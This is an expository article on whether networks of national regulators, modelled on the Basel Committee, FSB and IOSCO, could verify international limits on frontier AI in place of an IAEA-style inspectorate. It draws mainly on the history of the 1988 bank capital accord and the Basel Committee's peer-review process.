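# Networks of national regulators as an alternative to an international AI inspectorate

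## What regulator networks and international inspectorates are

If states agreed to limit frontier AI, the most capable AI models at any given time, someone would need to check that each state kept to the limit. Nuclear agreements rely on an inspectorate, an international body with its own staff and a legal right to enter sites and check whether states are complying. In finance, which has no inspectorate, national regulators of banks and securities markets agree on common standards, write them into law at home and then assess one another's work. Scholars call this arrangement a transgovernmental network, a standing group of national regulators who deal with one another directly, without a treaty body above them. Governments that would refuse to let foreign inspectors into an AI laboratory might still accept a network, so it matters how much a network can verify.

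### The International Atomic Energy Agency as an inspectorate

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Under its founding treaty, its staff may not take instructions from any government, including their own. The IAEA reports that in 2024 it applied these checks, which it calls safeguards, for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

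Even an inspectorate depends on states to let it in. The IAEA's statute gives inspectors access at all times to all relevant places and people, but the agreements states later signed are narrower, and a state can break those too. In March, the Director General of the IAEA (2026) told the agency's board that Iran had given inspectors no access to the nuclear facilities attacked in June 2025, although its safeguards agreement required it. In September the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The board's complaint was that Iran had failed to cooperate with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to ABC News in *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

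The agency's own power is roughly limited to investigating and reporting what it finds, and any enforcement has to come from states. But it does collect its own evidence. Inspectors found those traces at sites Iran had not declared, so a review of Iran's paperwork would not have revealed them.

### Three networks in finance

The oldest of the financial networks here is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Central bank governors from the Group of Ten rich economies set it up at the end of 1974, after the failure of the West German bank Herstatt disturbed international currency and banking markets. One early aim was to ensure that no bank with foreign branches escaped supervision. A supervisor is the national authority that licenses, examines and can sanction financial firms. The Committee now has 45 member institutions, all central banks or supervisors, from 28 jurisdictions. Its secretariat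 is based in Basel at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, and consists mostly of officials on temporary loan from the members. The Committee decides by consensus. Its *Charter* states that it "does not possess any formal supranational authority" and that its decisions "do not have legal force."

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has a wider remit. It monitors the financial system as a whole and coordinates specialised bodies, including the Basel Committee. Finance ministers and central bank governors of the Group of Seven created its predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, in 1999. In 2009, during the financial crisis, the leaders of the Group of Twenty (G20) re-established it as the FSB with a broader mandate. Its members include finance ministries as well as central banks and regulators, so, as the FSB points out, the people who agree a policy also have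 the authority to carry it out. According to the FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance*, its plenary consists of representatives of 25 jurisdictions and ten international bodies and decides by consensus, and its secretariat has only 40 members, most of them on loan. Article 23 of the *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) states that the charter "is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations." The membership list, as amended in 2018, includes the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve as well as the Chinese and Russian finance ministries and central banks. Any arrangement for AI would need at least the United States and China.

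Securities regulators, who oversee markets in shares and bonds, have had their own network, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), since 1983. Its members regulate more than 95% of the world's securities markets, in some 130 jurisdictions, and its secretariat in Madrid has both permanent staff and staff on loan from members (IOSCO 2026). Unlike the other two networks, IOSCO takes votes, but in 2015 its members added an article to the by-laws under which its standards and decisions "are not binding" and taking part in its work does not limit a member's choices about its own rules (IOSCO 2015). The by-laws' section on sanctions allows members to suspend or expel a regulator that repeatedly fails to pay its contributions, but it contains no penalty for ignoring a standard.

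These disclaimers are deliberate, because a bank supervisor or securities commission generally cannot sign a treaty for its country. The wording lets its officials agree on a standard without claiming that authority.

### From an agreed standard to a published review

All three bodies work through much the same cycle, and a bank's capital ratio is the easiest way to follow it. The ratio is the bank's loss-absorbing capital (roughly, its owners' money) divided by its risk-weighted assets, which are its assets, each multiplied by a factor for its riskiness. Take a bank that has lent 200 in home loans, with a factor of 0.5 for loans of that kind. Its risk-weighted assets are 100. If its capital is 10, then

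capital ratio = 10 ÷ 100 = 10%.

The Basel Committee's first capital accord, in 1988, set a minimum of 8%, so this bank passes with a little to spare.

The cycle starts when the members agree on a standard such as that minimum, after putting a draft out for public comment. In the next stage, national implementation, each member turns the standard into binding national law and enforces it at home. The bank has no legal duty to meet the standard until then. Basel standards are minimum requirements, so a country may set stricter rules. Where a country cannot copy the text word for word, the Basel Committee asks for the closest equivalent it can manage.

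Members next report their progress, and the network organises a peer review, in which officials from other members assess one member's rules or practice. The Basel Committee has run such reviews since 2012 under its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP). Finally, the network publishes its findings, which is its main way to put pressure on members. Members of the FSB similarly commit to implement international standards and undergo periodic peer reviews, and the FSB reports on how well they keep those commitments.

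Checking happens at two levels. The supervisor examines the bank and has the legal power to inspect its records. Foreign peers examine the supervisor and its rules, but see only what the member agrees to show them. The supervisor has to catch a bank that hides its losses, and if it ignores the problem, the peers have to notice from outside. An inspectorate would send its own staff to the bank instead of relying on the national supervisor.

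The best-known defence of regulator networks is *A New World Order* (2004) by Anne-Marie Slaughter, an American international lawyer. Slaughter argues that people need more government at the global level, because so many problems cross borders, but have good reason to fear a central world government. In Slaughter's account, regulators, judges and legislators already get around this dilemma by working directly with their counterparts abroad. They share information, help enforce one another's laws and bring their rules closer together. Power stays with national officials, who answer to their own legislatures and courts and have a reputation among their peers to protect. The network can also revise a standard without waiting for dozens of parliaments to ratify a treaty. Critics reply that officials who settle rules among themselves in Basel are not very accountable to anyone, a worry Slaughter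 takes seriously. The case for networks is also most convincing where officials already want roughly the same thing, and a limit on frontier AI might have to hold between governments that do not.

### What there would be to check in AI

A frontier AI limit is an agreed ceiling or condition on training or releasing the most capable AI models. States might agree, for example, to cap training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, at 10^27 operations. They might also require a capability test before public release, such as a test of whether the model would help a user build a biological weapon. Or they could agree to a pause, during which nobody trains a model more capable than those that already exist.

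Different AI rules require different evidence. To check a compute ceiling, an official needs records of which chips ran, for how long and on what workloads. A capability test requires access to the model itself. A pause looks hardest to check, because the official has to establish that nobody is running a large training job anywhere, including in undeclared data centres. Bank regulators checking capital ratios don't really face that problem, since banks need a licence and a bank that takes deposits from the public is difficult to hide.

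AI institutes might do this work. They are national public bodies that test advanced AI systems, whether they have "safety", "security" or "standards" in their names. Several already run joint tests through an international network. AI institutes are the closest counterpart to the bank supervisor in the cycle above, although testing a model is a much narrower job than supervising a firm.

### Proposals for an AI inspectorate and for a body modelled on finance

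Proposals for an inspectorate came early and have had more attention than proposals for networks. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and two colleagues called for an international oversight body similar to the IAEA. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, and finds that nuclear models dominate proposals about catastrophic risk and international security. Some proposals go further than inspection. A 2024 work by Emery-Xu and colleagues, which Hatz discusses, revived the idea of international control from the late 1940s, when American officials proposed that an international organisation should own all dangerous nuclear activities.

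Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, a group that included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, outlined four institutions in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). One of these, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set international standards, help states implement them and possibly monitor compliance. As precedents they cited the IAEA, the UN's civil aviation agency, and the Financial Action Task Force, a network of governments that sets standards against money laundering. The organization could therefore be an inspectorate or something much closer to a network, depending on how it monitored compliance. They expected adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be "highly difficult", though they allowed that the major powers could share an interest in the safety of advanced systems. They also left open what would induce states to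 join.

Critics of the nuclear comparison object that AI has uses across the whole economy, that private companies do most of the development, and that software is harder to detect than uranium. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful, partly because it shows what would not work. Politics may be as big an obstacle as detection. In 1946 the United States put the Baruch Plan for international nuclear control to the United Nations, and it failed. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude in a 2025 study that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American nuclear dominance. They expect rivals to see any AI scheme that freezes one country's lead the same way. In their account, the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading.

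A more recent proposal, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), puts the United Nations at the centre. It came from a programme led by Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Its contributors argue that rules made by single countries or regions "struggle to impose effective constraints" on a technology that crosses borders so easily. This directly challenges the network model, in which the only binding rules are national. They also note China's proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

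Fewer people have looked to financial regulation for a model. A partial example is "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe that Hatz groups with the nuclear-inspired proposals. Member states would each regulate frontier AI under their own law, as in a network, and would share the benefits of AI widely. They would also jointly restrict the supply of chips and other essential inputs to states that stayed out. None of the three financial networks has such a penalty in its charter or by-laws.

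The clearest borrowing from the Financial Stability Board (FSB) is the "Geotechnology Stability Board" that the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023. National regulators and international standard-setters would pool their expertise to prevent or contain AI-related crises. The proposal gives only limited support to verification by network, because Bremmer and Suleyman wanted a separate arrangement, closer to arms control, to manage the rivalry between the United States and China and to stop dangerous systems from spreading. That arrangement would do most of the checking of limits on frontier AI, and the board would do little, if any.

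## The 1988 bank capital accord and the role of dominant markets

The 1988 capital accord is the usual example of what a network of regulators can achieve without a treaty. Officials from twelve countries agreed on a minimum capital ratio, and by the late 1990s more than 100 countries had put it into their own rules. But many scholars attribute the accord mainly to the size of the American and British financial markets. If they are right, a network without a dominant market behind it, in AI or elsewhere, can't count on the same result.

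### From the debt crisis to the 8% minimum

In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could no longer service its foreign debt, and other Latin American countries soon followed. American banks had lent these countries more than they could afford to lose. The nine largest had lent 140% of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil alone, according to Thomas Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) planned to lend the debtor governments enough to keep up their payments. For this it needed 47% more resources, including $8.4 billion from the United States. Congress approved the money but demanded stricter bank regulation and higher capital requirements in return.

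The banks objected that they would lose business to foreign competitors, especially Japanese ones. To illustrate, suppose shareholders expect a return of 15% a year and depositors 5%. A bank that funds 100 of loans with 6 of capital and 94 of deposits pays 0.9 + 4.7 = 5.6 a year for its money. A competitor with 3 of capital and 97 of deposits pays 0.45 + 4.85 = 5.3, so it can charge 0.3 percentage points less on every loan. In principle, the competitor's shareholders should want a higher return for the extra risk, but the Japanese government's policy of letting no bank fail probably kept that extra return small.

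American regulators therefore wanted other countries to raise their requirements at the same time. The Basel Committee had worked for years on ways to compare capital ratios across countries, without agreeing on a minimum. In January 1986 the three federal bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), proposed a risk-weighted rule for American banks only, and the banks protested again. *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation* (Tamura 2005) recounts how the regulators then bypassed the Committee and approached the Bank of England, which supervised British banks at the time. The Bank of England had its own reasons to agree: it disliked a standard emerging in the European Community, it wanted a way to deal with new financial instruments, and thinly capitalised Japanese banks were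 putting pressure on the City of London too.

The negotiators struggled most over what to count as capital, since each country accepted some instruments that the other rejected. They agreed to count the undisputed kinds in full and the disputed kinds only up to a limit. The two countries published their proposal on 8 January 1987. The accompanying notice, the Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987), announced a single published minimum for all banks in both countries, with risk weights from 0% to 100%. Officials hoped that other countries, "notably Japan", would follow. The joint text, *Agreed Proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (Federal Reserve, OCC, FDIC and Bank of England), gives its principal objective as convergence among countries with major banking centres, and neither this objective nor the notice contains a threat.

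Japanese banks did more than a third of the world's international lending, and they needed access to New York and London to do it. Tamura, who interviewed regulators and bankers in Japan and Britain, found that the banks feared exclusion from both markets. They thought the proposed capital standard was meant to slow their growth. Mitsui Bank, whose president chaired the Japanese banking federation, sent objections to the authorities in Japan, Britain and the United States. But the banks saw no choice except to bargain for better terms.

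Japanese banks most wanted to count the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital. They owned large stakes in other companies, many of which had risen far above their purchase price. When Japan raised this in Basel in April 1987, the American and British delegates replied that share prices were too volatile. The eventual compromise allowed banks to count 45% of such gains as tier 2 capital, the lower-quality kind. A bank that paid 20 for shares now worth 120 has a gain of 100, of which 45 counts. If the shares fall to 60, the gain is 40 and only 18 counts. The bank has lost 27 of capital, enough to support about 340 of risk-weighted assets at a ratio of 8%. Japanese share prices more than halved between the end of 1989 and the summer of 1992, so the banks lost a good deal of the capital they had counted under this concession.

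The Group of Ten's central bankers agreed on the accord in December 1987, and the Basel Committee published it in July 1988. Internationally active banks had until the end of 1992 to reach a capital ratio of 8%, with at least half of that in core capital such as shareholders' equity. The accord's two stated aims, quoted in a critical Cato Institute analysis, were a sounder international banking system and "diminishing an existing source of competitive inequality among international banks". The second is a fairly open reference to the complaints about Japan.

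### How a large market can make other countries follow

In the dominant-market explanation, a country with a large financial market first tightens its rules for domestic reasons, such as a banking crisis. Its banks complain that foreign competitors can now undercut them. The government can give way or press other countries to adopt the same rule, and it has leverage because their banks want to do business in its market. It makes comparable rules a condition of entry, or lets foreign banks suspect that it will. Those banks then have a reason to accept the rule and to want their own government to join the negotiations. As more countries adopt the rule, the rest have more to lose by staying out.

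Scholars disagree about how much coercion the 1988 accord involved, and on whose behalf. In articles from 1989 and 1992, Ethan Kapstein described a dilemma that all bank regulators face. They want a stable banking system but also want their own banks to stay competitive, so each hesitates to raise capital requirements alone. He credits American and British leadership with ending the stalemate, but gives almost equal weight to a shared purpose, since the central bankers by then largely agreed on what was wrong and how to measure it.

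Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors gave a much less favorable account in 1998. In their view, American politicians wanted to satisfy voters who resented paying for the banks' mistakes, without making American banks bear the whole cost of stricter rules. An international standard shifted part of that cost to Japanese banks. Japan would have preferred no agreement, but the threat of market closure ruled that out. Oatley and Nabors call this redistributive cooperation, meaning an agreement that leaves at least one member worse off.

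David Andrew Singer's 2004 account focuses on the regulators themselves. A legislature leaves them alone as long as banks are both reasonably safe and reasonably profitable. If a shock such as the debt crisis leaves no domestic rule that can achieve both, regulators seek an international standard to keep the legislature from intervening. This would explain why securities regulators failed to agree on a capital standard for securities firms a few years later. The American securities regulator was under no comparable pressure and had little reason to compromise.

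In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), Daniel Drezner focuses more on whether a standard holds than on who asks for it. He argues that this depends on the governments with the largest internal markets, today the United States and the European Union. If they agree, smaller countries adjust, either to keep market access or because they expect pressure. If they disagree, competing standards appear or the common one exists only on paper. (The United States and the European Union both later departed from parts of Basel III, the Committee's standard after the 2008 financial crisis.) Drezner treats bodies such as the Basel Committee largely as tools that the big governments choose because the membership is small and congenial.

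Gadinis, a legal scholar, adds that when trading concentrates in one place, American policymakers can protect their position by keeping foreign competitors out. But bank lending takes place in many markets at once, so shutting Japanese banks out of New York would still have left them free to undercut American banks elsewhere. Only a common standard could remove the Japanese banks' advantage in every market.

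Tamura offers Japan's Ministry of Finance as a counterexample to Oatley and Nabors's argument. The ministry had tried to make Japanese banks hold more capital, most recently through guidance in 1986, but the banks had not complied. Some of its officials worried that the banks were growing abroad faster than they were learning to manage risk. An international standard gave the officials outside pressure they could use at home. This weakens the idea that the United States simply imposed the accord on Japan, though I would not say it refutes it.

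 The ministry joined only after the Americans and British had acted, and it fought hard over the unrealised gains.

### Simmons's two questions and four outcomes

A dominant market does not always need to pressure other countries into adopting its rules. In *The International Politics of Harmonization*, Simmons (2001) assumes that a dominant financial centre, the United States and to some extent Britain, adopts a new rule and will not reverse it whatever others do. What happens next depends on whether other countries gain by copying the rule and whether their refusal harms the dominant centre.

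| Do others gain by copying? | Does their refusal harm the centre? | Expected outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Market incentives spread the rule, and an international body gives information and technical help | Bank capital |
| No | Yes | The centre applies political pressure, often through an international body that monitors and punishes | Money laundering |
| Yes | No | The rule spreads by itself, and international bodies stay weak | Accounting rules for companies selling shares |
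| No | No | Little harmonisation, and no strong international body | Sharing information about securities fraud |

Bank capital is in the top row because banks lend heavily to one another. Between 1983 and 1997, these loans averaged about 58% of bank assets in the countries that reported figures, so a weak foreign bank could pass its losses on to American banks. Other countries also had a reason to copy the rule, since a bank from a poorly regulated country looks like a riskier partner.

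Money laundering creates the opposite incentive, because each country that tightens its rules makes secrecy more profitable for those that don't. Bankers in Liechtenstein complained that even a mild duty to report suspicious activity threatened their competitiveness. In 1988 Congress authorized the president to cut uncooperative foreign banks off from the American payment-clearing system, but the law achieved little. The United States then turned to a multilateral body, the Financial Action Task Force.

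Accounting needed no such effort. A foreign company that wanted a New York listing had to present its accounts under American rules, and many companies thought the listing was worth it. The German carmaker Daimler-Benz reported a profit of 615 million marks for 1993, which became a loss of 1.8 billion under American rules. Other countries' accounting rules might confuse investors, but they did not endanger the American financial system.

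Securities regulators dislike giving confidential information to foreigners, and fraud abroad usually does the United States limited harm. Simmons therefore expected little harmonisation, but concedes that this was not quite right. By the end of 1997, American regulators had recorded more than ninety bilateral agreements and similar arrangements. They could deal with one country at a time, so they did not need a strong international body.

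Simmons chose the four cases to illustrate the four combinations, so they are a fairly easy test. The classification of bank capital is also open to dispute. Simmons counts the wish to do business in New York and London as a market incentive, while Oatley and Nabors count the fear of losing that business as coercion. The Japanese banks' reaction fits both descriptions. The distinction matters in practice because no threat is needed if countries follow for the sake of a good reputation, but some country must be willing to shut foreign banks out if they follow to keep market access.

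### Learning, investors and voluntary adoption

Officials in the network learned from one another, which explains much of the accord's content, and the deal between Britain and the United States explains its timing. The Bank of England acknowledged that the two countries' 1987 proposal drew on two years of work in the Basel Committee and resembled the system already in use in Britain. The idea of sorting capital into tiers also came from the Committee. But its members had discussed all this for years without settling on a minimum. In April 1987, three months after the Anglo-American announcement, they decided to move quickly towards a common standard based on the proposal.

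Pressure from investors may also have led banks to hold more capital. The governor of Australia's central bank observed in 1995 that once the Group of Ten had adopted capital requirements, banks from other countries risked looking inferior. By the end of 1993, all of the Group of Ten's internationally active banks were above the 8% minimum, many of them well above it. That fits the idea that a high ratio had become a selling point, although a cautious bank would also keep a margin to avoid falling below the minimum in a bad year.

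The spread of the accord to countries outside the Committee is harder to attribute to American threats. In a 1994 survey that Simmons cites, all 129 countries had some kind of capital requirement, and 92% reported a risk-weighted approach like Basel's. Quillin, in a study of the accord's negotiation, points out that this happened without an enforcement mechanism or a systematic political campaign. According to *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020), large banks and regulators in poorer countries want a good reputation with foreign investors and regulators, politicians want foreign capital, and ideas arrive from international policy circles.

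Some of these cases may not have been truly voluntary. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, Indonesia planned to raise its banks' minimum ratio from 4% to 8% and then 10%, although recapitalising the banks was expected to cost nearly 15% of national income. South Korea and Thailand made similar commitments. Simmons attributes these commitments mostly to market pressure. But the evidence comes largely from policy memoranda that the three governments wrote while seeking help from the IMF, and all of those plans included the Basel standards. A government in that position is hardly free to refuse, so we can't tell from these cases how much of the pressure came from investors and how much from lenders.

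### What bank share prices show about winners and losers

If the accord cost Japanese banks money, their share prices should have fallen on news of it. Several economists have tested this with event studies, which compare a share's return around an announcement with the return expected from the market's overall movement. The difference is an estimate of how much investors thought the news changed the share's value.

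Thomas Eyssell and Nasser Arshadi found in *The wealth effects of the risk based capital requirement in banking* (1990) that the shares of large, publicly traded banks generally fell when the Basel Committee announced its plans. Banks with less capital than the new minimum lost the most, as one would expect if the rule would be costly for them.

Wagster (1996), in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks*, estimated that shareholders of Japanese banks gained 31.63%, and found no significant effect for shareholders of other banks. Wagster concluded that the accord did not remove the Japanese banks' pricing advantage. This counts against Oatley and Nabors, whose argument requires Japan to lose. It counts less against the claim that market access led Japan to join, because a country can join under pressure and still negotiate good terms.

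Share prices reflect what investors expected, which may not be what happened. Japan was in the middle of a stock market boom in 1987 and 1988, and few investors foresaw how much capital the banks would lose when it ended. The reliability of an event study also depends on the dates chosen, and other news may affect prices on those days.

The accord also left some choices to each country, such as which instruments to accept as tier 2 capital. *Market Reaction to National Discretion in Implementing the Basle Accord* (Wagster, Kolari and Cooper, 1996) tested whether these choices favoured any country's banks. Individual announcements moved share prices, but together they gave no country's banks a systematic advantage. The study measured investors' reactions to announced choices, so it offers little evidence about later or unannounced leniency.

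### Cosmetic compliance in Japan and East Asia

Such leniency became common in Japan in the 1990s. At first, though, the accord did change banks' behaviour. *Impacts of the Basle Capital Standard on Japanese Banks' Behavior* (Ito and Sasaki, 2002) studied the years from 1990 to 1993, when falling share prices were reducing banks' unrealised gains. Banks with lower capital ratios tended to cut lending and issue more subordinated debt, which counts as tier 2 capital. Both steps raise the ratio, but subordinated debt adds no shareholder equity. Some banks later moved from the 8% standard to a 4% requirement that Japan kept for purely domestic banks.

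As bad loans piled up, the Japanese authorities made the capital ratio easier to meet. Supervisors were slow to make banks recognise losses on loans that borrowers would never repay, and a loan still carried at full value does not reduce a bank's capital. In 1998 Japan also passed a law that allowed banks to revalue their land. Many had bought it long ago at prices far below its current value, so the revaluation increased their capital on paper without giving them any more cash. *Revisiting the Level Playing Field* (Allen and Chakraborty, 2007) describes the law as regulatory forbearance and treats it as a divergence from the international requirements.

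Hyoung-kyu Chey's 2006 study of Japan between 1998 and 2003 describes cosmetic compliance, in which a country adopts the standard and reports satisfactory ratios while its supervisors let banks fall short of the standard's purpose. Japan had reason to do this, because openly abandoning the 8% minimum would have hurt its banks abroad, but strict enforcement would have forced weak banks to close or to stop lending in a recession. Tamura reaches a similar conclusion about the 1990s and blames both the supervisors' limited capacity and their lack of will. Japan's experience also counts against the explanation based on investor pressure, since supervisors remained lenient even though international investors were watching Japanese banks throughout.

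Andrew Walter found much the same pattern, and called it mock compliance, in *Governing Finance* (2008), a comparison of Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand after the 1997 crisis. Mock compliance is most likely where real compliance would be expensive for powerful domestic firms and where outsiders have trouble observing what the firms do. Capital ratios meet both conditions. Anyone can read the 8% minimum in a country's rules, but judging whether a bank has valued its loans honestly requires access to its files.

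These cases show the limits of the dominant-market explanation. A threat to market access can lead a country to put a rule into law, and perhaps to keep it there. To make a supervisor enforce the rule, the dominant country would also have to know when enforcement was failing, and the 1988 accord gave it no right to check. In Oatley's view, countries should have agreed on broad objectives, left the detailed rules to each government, and set up an international process to review those rules.

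## How the Basel Committee reviews its members' rules and what the reviews detect

For its first four decades or so, the Basel Committee had no process of its own for checking what members did with its standards. It left implementation to each country, and left assessment to the IMF and the World Bank, which examine national financial systems more broadly. After the 2008 crisis many people doubted that banks' capital ratios meant much, and in 2012 the Committee set up the RCAP. Das and Byres (2024), in *Basel Committee at 50*, recall that some members resisted parts of the new standards as memories of the crisis faded, and that some thought the assessments too mechanical. (Byres is a former secretary general of the Committee.)

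The programme has three strands. First, the Committee tracks whether members adopt its standards on time, relying mostly on members' own reports. Second, officials from other countries compare each member's rules with the agreed text. Third, when it sees a need, the Committee tests whether banks in different countries calculate their ratios consistently. The second strand, the actual peer review, is the closest existing model for a network of AI institutes that would review one another's rules.

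### How foreign officials read a country's rules

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) sets out the procedure. A review takes about a year and begins with the country assessing itself. The secretariat sends the national authorities a table 12 to 14 months before the planned publication date, and they return it completed six to eight months before that date. Meanwhile, the secretary general chooses a team leader, usually a member of the Committee or someone of similar rank, and the secretariat recruits assessors from other members' staff. A review of the rules on risk-weighted assets typically needs six assessors. The team must be independent of the country under review.

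The team leader and the country then agree on a scoping note, which lists the standards to compare, the dates and a sample of banks. The sampled banks must normally hold at least 60% of the assets of all the country's banks that are subject to the standard, so a few large banks can be enough. The secretariat can advise on the choice, because a country that picked its own sample could leave out the banks that its rules favour.

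Two assessors cover each part of the standard. The first goes through the national rules line by line and flags anything that does not clearly comply. The second removes the flagged points that make no practical difference, such as a different wording with the same effect. The remaining points are possible deviations, where the national rules are weaker than the standard. Only binding rules count, so a supervisor can't pass by issuing advice that banks are free to ignore. To decide whether a rule is binding, assessors ask, among other things, whether a court would uphold it and whether banks expect consequences for breaking it. Where the standard leaves a choice to each country, the team describes the choice in its report but does not grade it.

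The team next sends the country its questions and requests for data, and discusses its findings with the officials who wrote the rules. The team leader decides, after consulting the country, whether assessors will visit. Assessors may also meet bankers without the national authorities present, which gives them a source the authorities do not control, but the Committee wants these meetings to cover general issues, not individual banks.

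The country under review has to supply data only on the rules that seem to fall short of the Basel standard. If a rule's text matches the standard, the review team receives no figures on how banks apply the rule and has no reason to ask for them.

### From a deviation to a grade

For each deviation, the team estimates how much it matters for financial stability and fair competition between countries' banks. It calculates the effect on the ratios of the banks in the sample where it can, and otherwise relies on judgement. It also considers whether a deviation that is harmless today has a reasonable chance of becoming important within three years, for example because banks are moving into the business it covers.

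The team then grades each component of the standard and the country's rules as a whole, on the same scale:

| Grade | Combined effect of the deviations on stability or fair competition |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None |
| Largely compliant | Limited |
| Partially non-compliant | Significant |
| Non-compliant | Severe, or the country has not adopted the standard |

Until October 2025 the third grade was called "materially non-compliant". The Basel Committee (2025) renamed it to make the order of the grades clearer, since readers could not easily tell whether it ranked above or below "non-compliant". The new name also sounds milder.

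An invented case shows how the steps fit together. The Basel standard gives a loan to a large company without a credit rating a factor of 1.0, and allows 0.85 if the company is small. Suppose a country applies 0.85 to all unrated companies. One of its banks has capital of 12 and risk-weighted assets of 100, of which 34 come from 40 of loans to large unrated companies (40 × 0.85). Under the Basel factor those loans would count as 40 and the total would be 106, so

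capital ratio under national rules = 12 ÷ 100 = 12.0%

capital ratio under the Basel standard = 12 ÷ 106 = 11.3%.

The deviation raises the bank's reported ratio by 0.7 percentage points. The assessors repeat the calculation for the other banks in the sample. Suppose they also notice that the national rules omit a requirement that banks make their own checks on borrowers. Nobody can quantify that omission, so the assessors judge its importance. They may keep or lower the provisional grade because of it, but not raise it.

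The definitions of the grades contain no numerical thresholds, so two teams could reasonably disagree about whether 0.7 points is "limited" or "significant". If this team decides on "significant", the component is partially non-compliant. A review of risk-weighted assets has eight components. Even if the other seven are perfect, the overall grade should be no more than one notch above the worst component, so the country can normally get "largely compliant" at best. The Committee calls this limit a "soft expectation", and a team can depart from it if it explains why. Stricter rules elsewhere would not help the country, because the team is not allowed to offset the deviation against them.

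A member that has not issued its final rules by a fixed deadline automatically receives a temporary grade of "non-compliant" on the Committee's website, so it cannot avoid a bad grade by delaying. The deadline is 1 January 2026 for the leverage ratio, a simpler capital requirement, and 1 January 2028 for the newest standards on risk-weighted assets. Once the member publishes its rules, the grade changes to "to be determined" until a team has reviewed them.

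### Approval by the other members

About three months before publication, the country sees the draft report with its provisional grades and can comment. The published version includes the country's reply, but the Committee says the findings "should not become a matter of negotiation". A separate Review Team, typically three or four people independent of both the country and the assessors, checks whether the grades are proportionate to the deviations and consistent with earlier reviews.

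The full Committee approves the report by consensus. Officials from the country under review may speak at the meeting but take no part in the decision. If other members disagree, their views go into a footnote, so one friendly government probably can't suppress a report. Less visible leniency is harder to rule out, because officials may go easy on a country whose officials will later review theirs.

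The published grade is the only sanction, but some countries evidently care about it. South Korea's financial supervisor publicised the "compliant" grade that the country's leverage-ratio rules received in October 2026, and 이 (2026) added in the headline of *은행 과도한 빚 막는 한국의 자본규제가 국제 평가서 최고 등급 받았다* that South Korea had done better than the United Kingdom or Canada. The previous December, Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025) publicised a slightly lower British grade for rules on stable funding and large loans to a single borrower. Mostly financial outlets cover these grades, so the pressure comes mainly from investors and fellow regulators, and much less from voters.

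After its review is published, a country has to report back only if it changes its rules. It can then ask for a better grade. If it has decided to keep a deviation, the next review team normally just reconsiders how much the deviation matters.

### Why countries correct most deviations before publication

By December 2016 the Committee had reviewed the capital rules of all its members. The assessors found more than 1,000 deviations, and the members corrected the large majority of them during the reviews, according to the Basel Committee (2016). Indonesia, for instance, amended its regulations during 2016 to remove differences the review had identified, and received a final grade of "largely compliant" for its capital rules.

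Much of this is due to the cut-off date, which falls between two and a half and three months before publication. The team grades the rules in force on that day. If the country in the example raises its factor from 0.85 to 1.0 before the cut-off, the deviation no longer affects the grade and appears only in an annex that lists corrections. If it makes the change a month after the cut-off, the lower grade is published and stands until the country asks for a revision and the Committee agrees.

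The timing suits a regulator that can change its own rules quickly. A country receives the preliminary findings some months before the deadline but the provisional grades only shortly before it, so a country that needs an act of parliament may struggle to finish in time. It can ask for a postponement, normally of no more than three months, if the change would be binding and would make a real difference. Banks can have a further transition period, which in principle should not exceed six months.

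These corrections are the best evidence that a network can change national rules without any power to punish. The figure of 1,000 is less impressive than it looks, because a misplaced definition counts the same as a large capital discount. A country loses little by fixing small errors but has more reason to keep a deviation that saves its banks a lot of money. The European Union and the United States both kept some of these deviations and accepted lower grades.

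Reviews occasionally lead the Committee to reconsider its own standard instead of a member's rules. In November 2025 it agreed to re-examine parts of its stable-funding standard because reviewers had found the same deviations in several countries. This may be sensible if the text is impractical or unclear, but it could also reward members for ignoring a rule together.

### What a good grade leaves unchecked

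The Committee acknowledges that its reviews cover little. If a rule matches the standard, assessors do not have to verify that any bank obeys it. They do not judge whether banks have enough capital, whether the banking system could survive a shock or whether the supervisor does its job well. The IMF and the World Bank assess supervision separately.

A review under the Basel Committee's Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) would not have caught Japan's lenient treatment of bad loans in the 1990s. The reviewers would have compared Japan's rules with the Basel accord, found them largely compliant, and had no reason to examine individual loan files.

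A more recent case is Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender with about $209 billion in assets, which failed in March 2023. It had invested much of its customers' money in long-term, government-backed bonds, and those bonds lost value when interest rates rose. Accounting rules let the bank keep most of them on its books at cost, so its capital ratio remained well above the minimum. On 8 March it announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion, and the next day customers withdrew $42 billion. (Credit Suisse, a far larger bank, collapsed the same month, also with a ratio above the minimum.)

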